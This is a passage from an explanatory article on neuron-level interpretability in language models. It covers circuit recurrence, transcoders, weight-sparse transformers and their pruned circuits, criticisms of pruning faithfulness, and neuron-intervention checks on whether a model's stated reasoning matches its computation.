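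Ten percent is at least 22,900 neurons, so many of the non-recurring ones may have had only tiny effects. But recurrence was also low with smaller circuits, and removing a task's few recurring neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's recurring neurons did. When Li and Subramani used attention heads and whole layers instead, they recurred much more often but were much less specific to one task.

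They also compared two ways of estimating importance. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model can have several circuits with little overlap that each preserve its performance, so finding one circuit that works does not show that it is the only one. The three bed units are a simple example of this.

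Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates grouping and describing them. Its results include groups of neurons that affect the model's output, but a group's description still needs the same testing as a single neuron's label.

### Neurons inside learned features

Important neurons also reappear as learned features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer's computation using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features closely match a single neuron in both input and output. In late layers of the Gemma models they tested, these near-copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

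The near-copies were also more stable across training runs. In one comparison of transcoders with about 32,000 entries, 94% of the near-copies had a strong match in a second run, compared with about 9% of the other entries. This suggests that when learned features change from run to run, the ones that match neurons may be the best guide to the original layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced a layer with its most active neurons and a learned linear correction. This preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, although it reproduced the layer's output less accurately. At their strongest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder entries, but they were harder to interpret over their full range of activations, much like the image unit that responded strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs.

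### Networks trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models that were more likely to have small circuits, instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

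They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a target, while fixing everything else at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar overall performance. Removing just the circuit from the sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task.

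The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, so the average should fall as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would make the full model wrongly use one bracket instead of two, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. An explanation that correctly predicts new mistakes has stronger support than a label that fits examples already seen.

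The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with comparable capability. With a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero worsens the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues think this approach is unlikely ever to produce frontier models, and they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in small models, circuits for harder tasks contained polysemantic nodes.

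Setting weights to zero after training does not give the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that doing this to image transformers generally made their circuits larger. Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to use the other kind of mark. This preliminary test suggests a possible way to apply the method to ordinary models.

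### Circuits created by pruning

A researcher who replicated the method in 2026 argued that pruning, the search for small circuits, can produce an explanation that is wrong for the full model. The replication used three simple language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these circuits looked readable, as OpenAI had reported, but several further tests revealed problems.

In one task, the correct pronoun was "he" after a male name and "she" after a female one. The researcher replaced these targets with nonsensical ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task.

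Cancellation is one way this could happen. Suppose one node raises the score for "when" after female names, and another lowers it by the same amount. A circuit that keeps only the first node preserves a real contribution, but it favours "when" and the full model does not.

Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in a pruned circuit. In another circuit, pruning removed the mechanism that had made an attention head focus on the name. The remaining nodes could do the task without this mechanism because they hardly responded to words other than the name.

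The most revealing test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by picking the opposite of the second name's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have relied mainly on the second name. But pruning often found circuits that got almost all of them wrong.

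These results are a criticism of pruning, not of training with sparse weights. The replication fixed removed nodes at zero, while OpenAI had fixed them at their average values. The researcher thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though much larger ones. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits did not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by estimated effect instead of searching directly for a set that gave the right answers. This probably reduces the risk of finding a circuit that the network does not use, but they still tested the result by fixing all other neurons at once. A stricter test removes many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant neurons, including subsets chosen as the most likely to change the behaviour, and checks that it stays the same.

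Circuits are also hard to compare. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained ordinary and weight-sparse models to choose steps in simple proofs. When several attention heads had equal scores, choosing among them by a fixed rule made two models' circuits look similar, but choosing at random made the overlap much lower. In a more direct ablation test, removing nodes that appeared only in circuits for combined rules reduced a sparse model's accuracy on proofs that combined rules, while largely preserving its accuracy on proofs that used one rule.

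### Checking a model's reasoning

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answers "Austin" and explains that Dallas is in Texas. An active Texas neuron does not show that the model used this fact, because the model might have linked Dallas directly to Austin. A better check is to set the neurons that seem to represent "Texas" to the values they have in a question about California. If the model uses the state to find the capital, it should now answer "Sacramento".

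If the answer does not change, the model may have skipped Texas, or other neurons may carry the same information. The checker should then try changing larger groups of neurons, or a direction that captures their shared signal. If the answer does change, the checker should repeat the test with other cities and different wording, without using those examples to choose the neurons. All these changes should be made in the full model, because a pruned circuit may follow a rule that the full model does not use.

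Even if the test succeeds, something else may also have influenced the answer. The model could use Texas to reach its answer and also respond to a hint in the prompt that its explanation doesn't mention. The checker can test for a suspected hint by removing it or changing the neurons that respond to it. Ruling out every hidden influence is much harder because it requires a way to account for the neurons that have no useful label.
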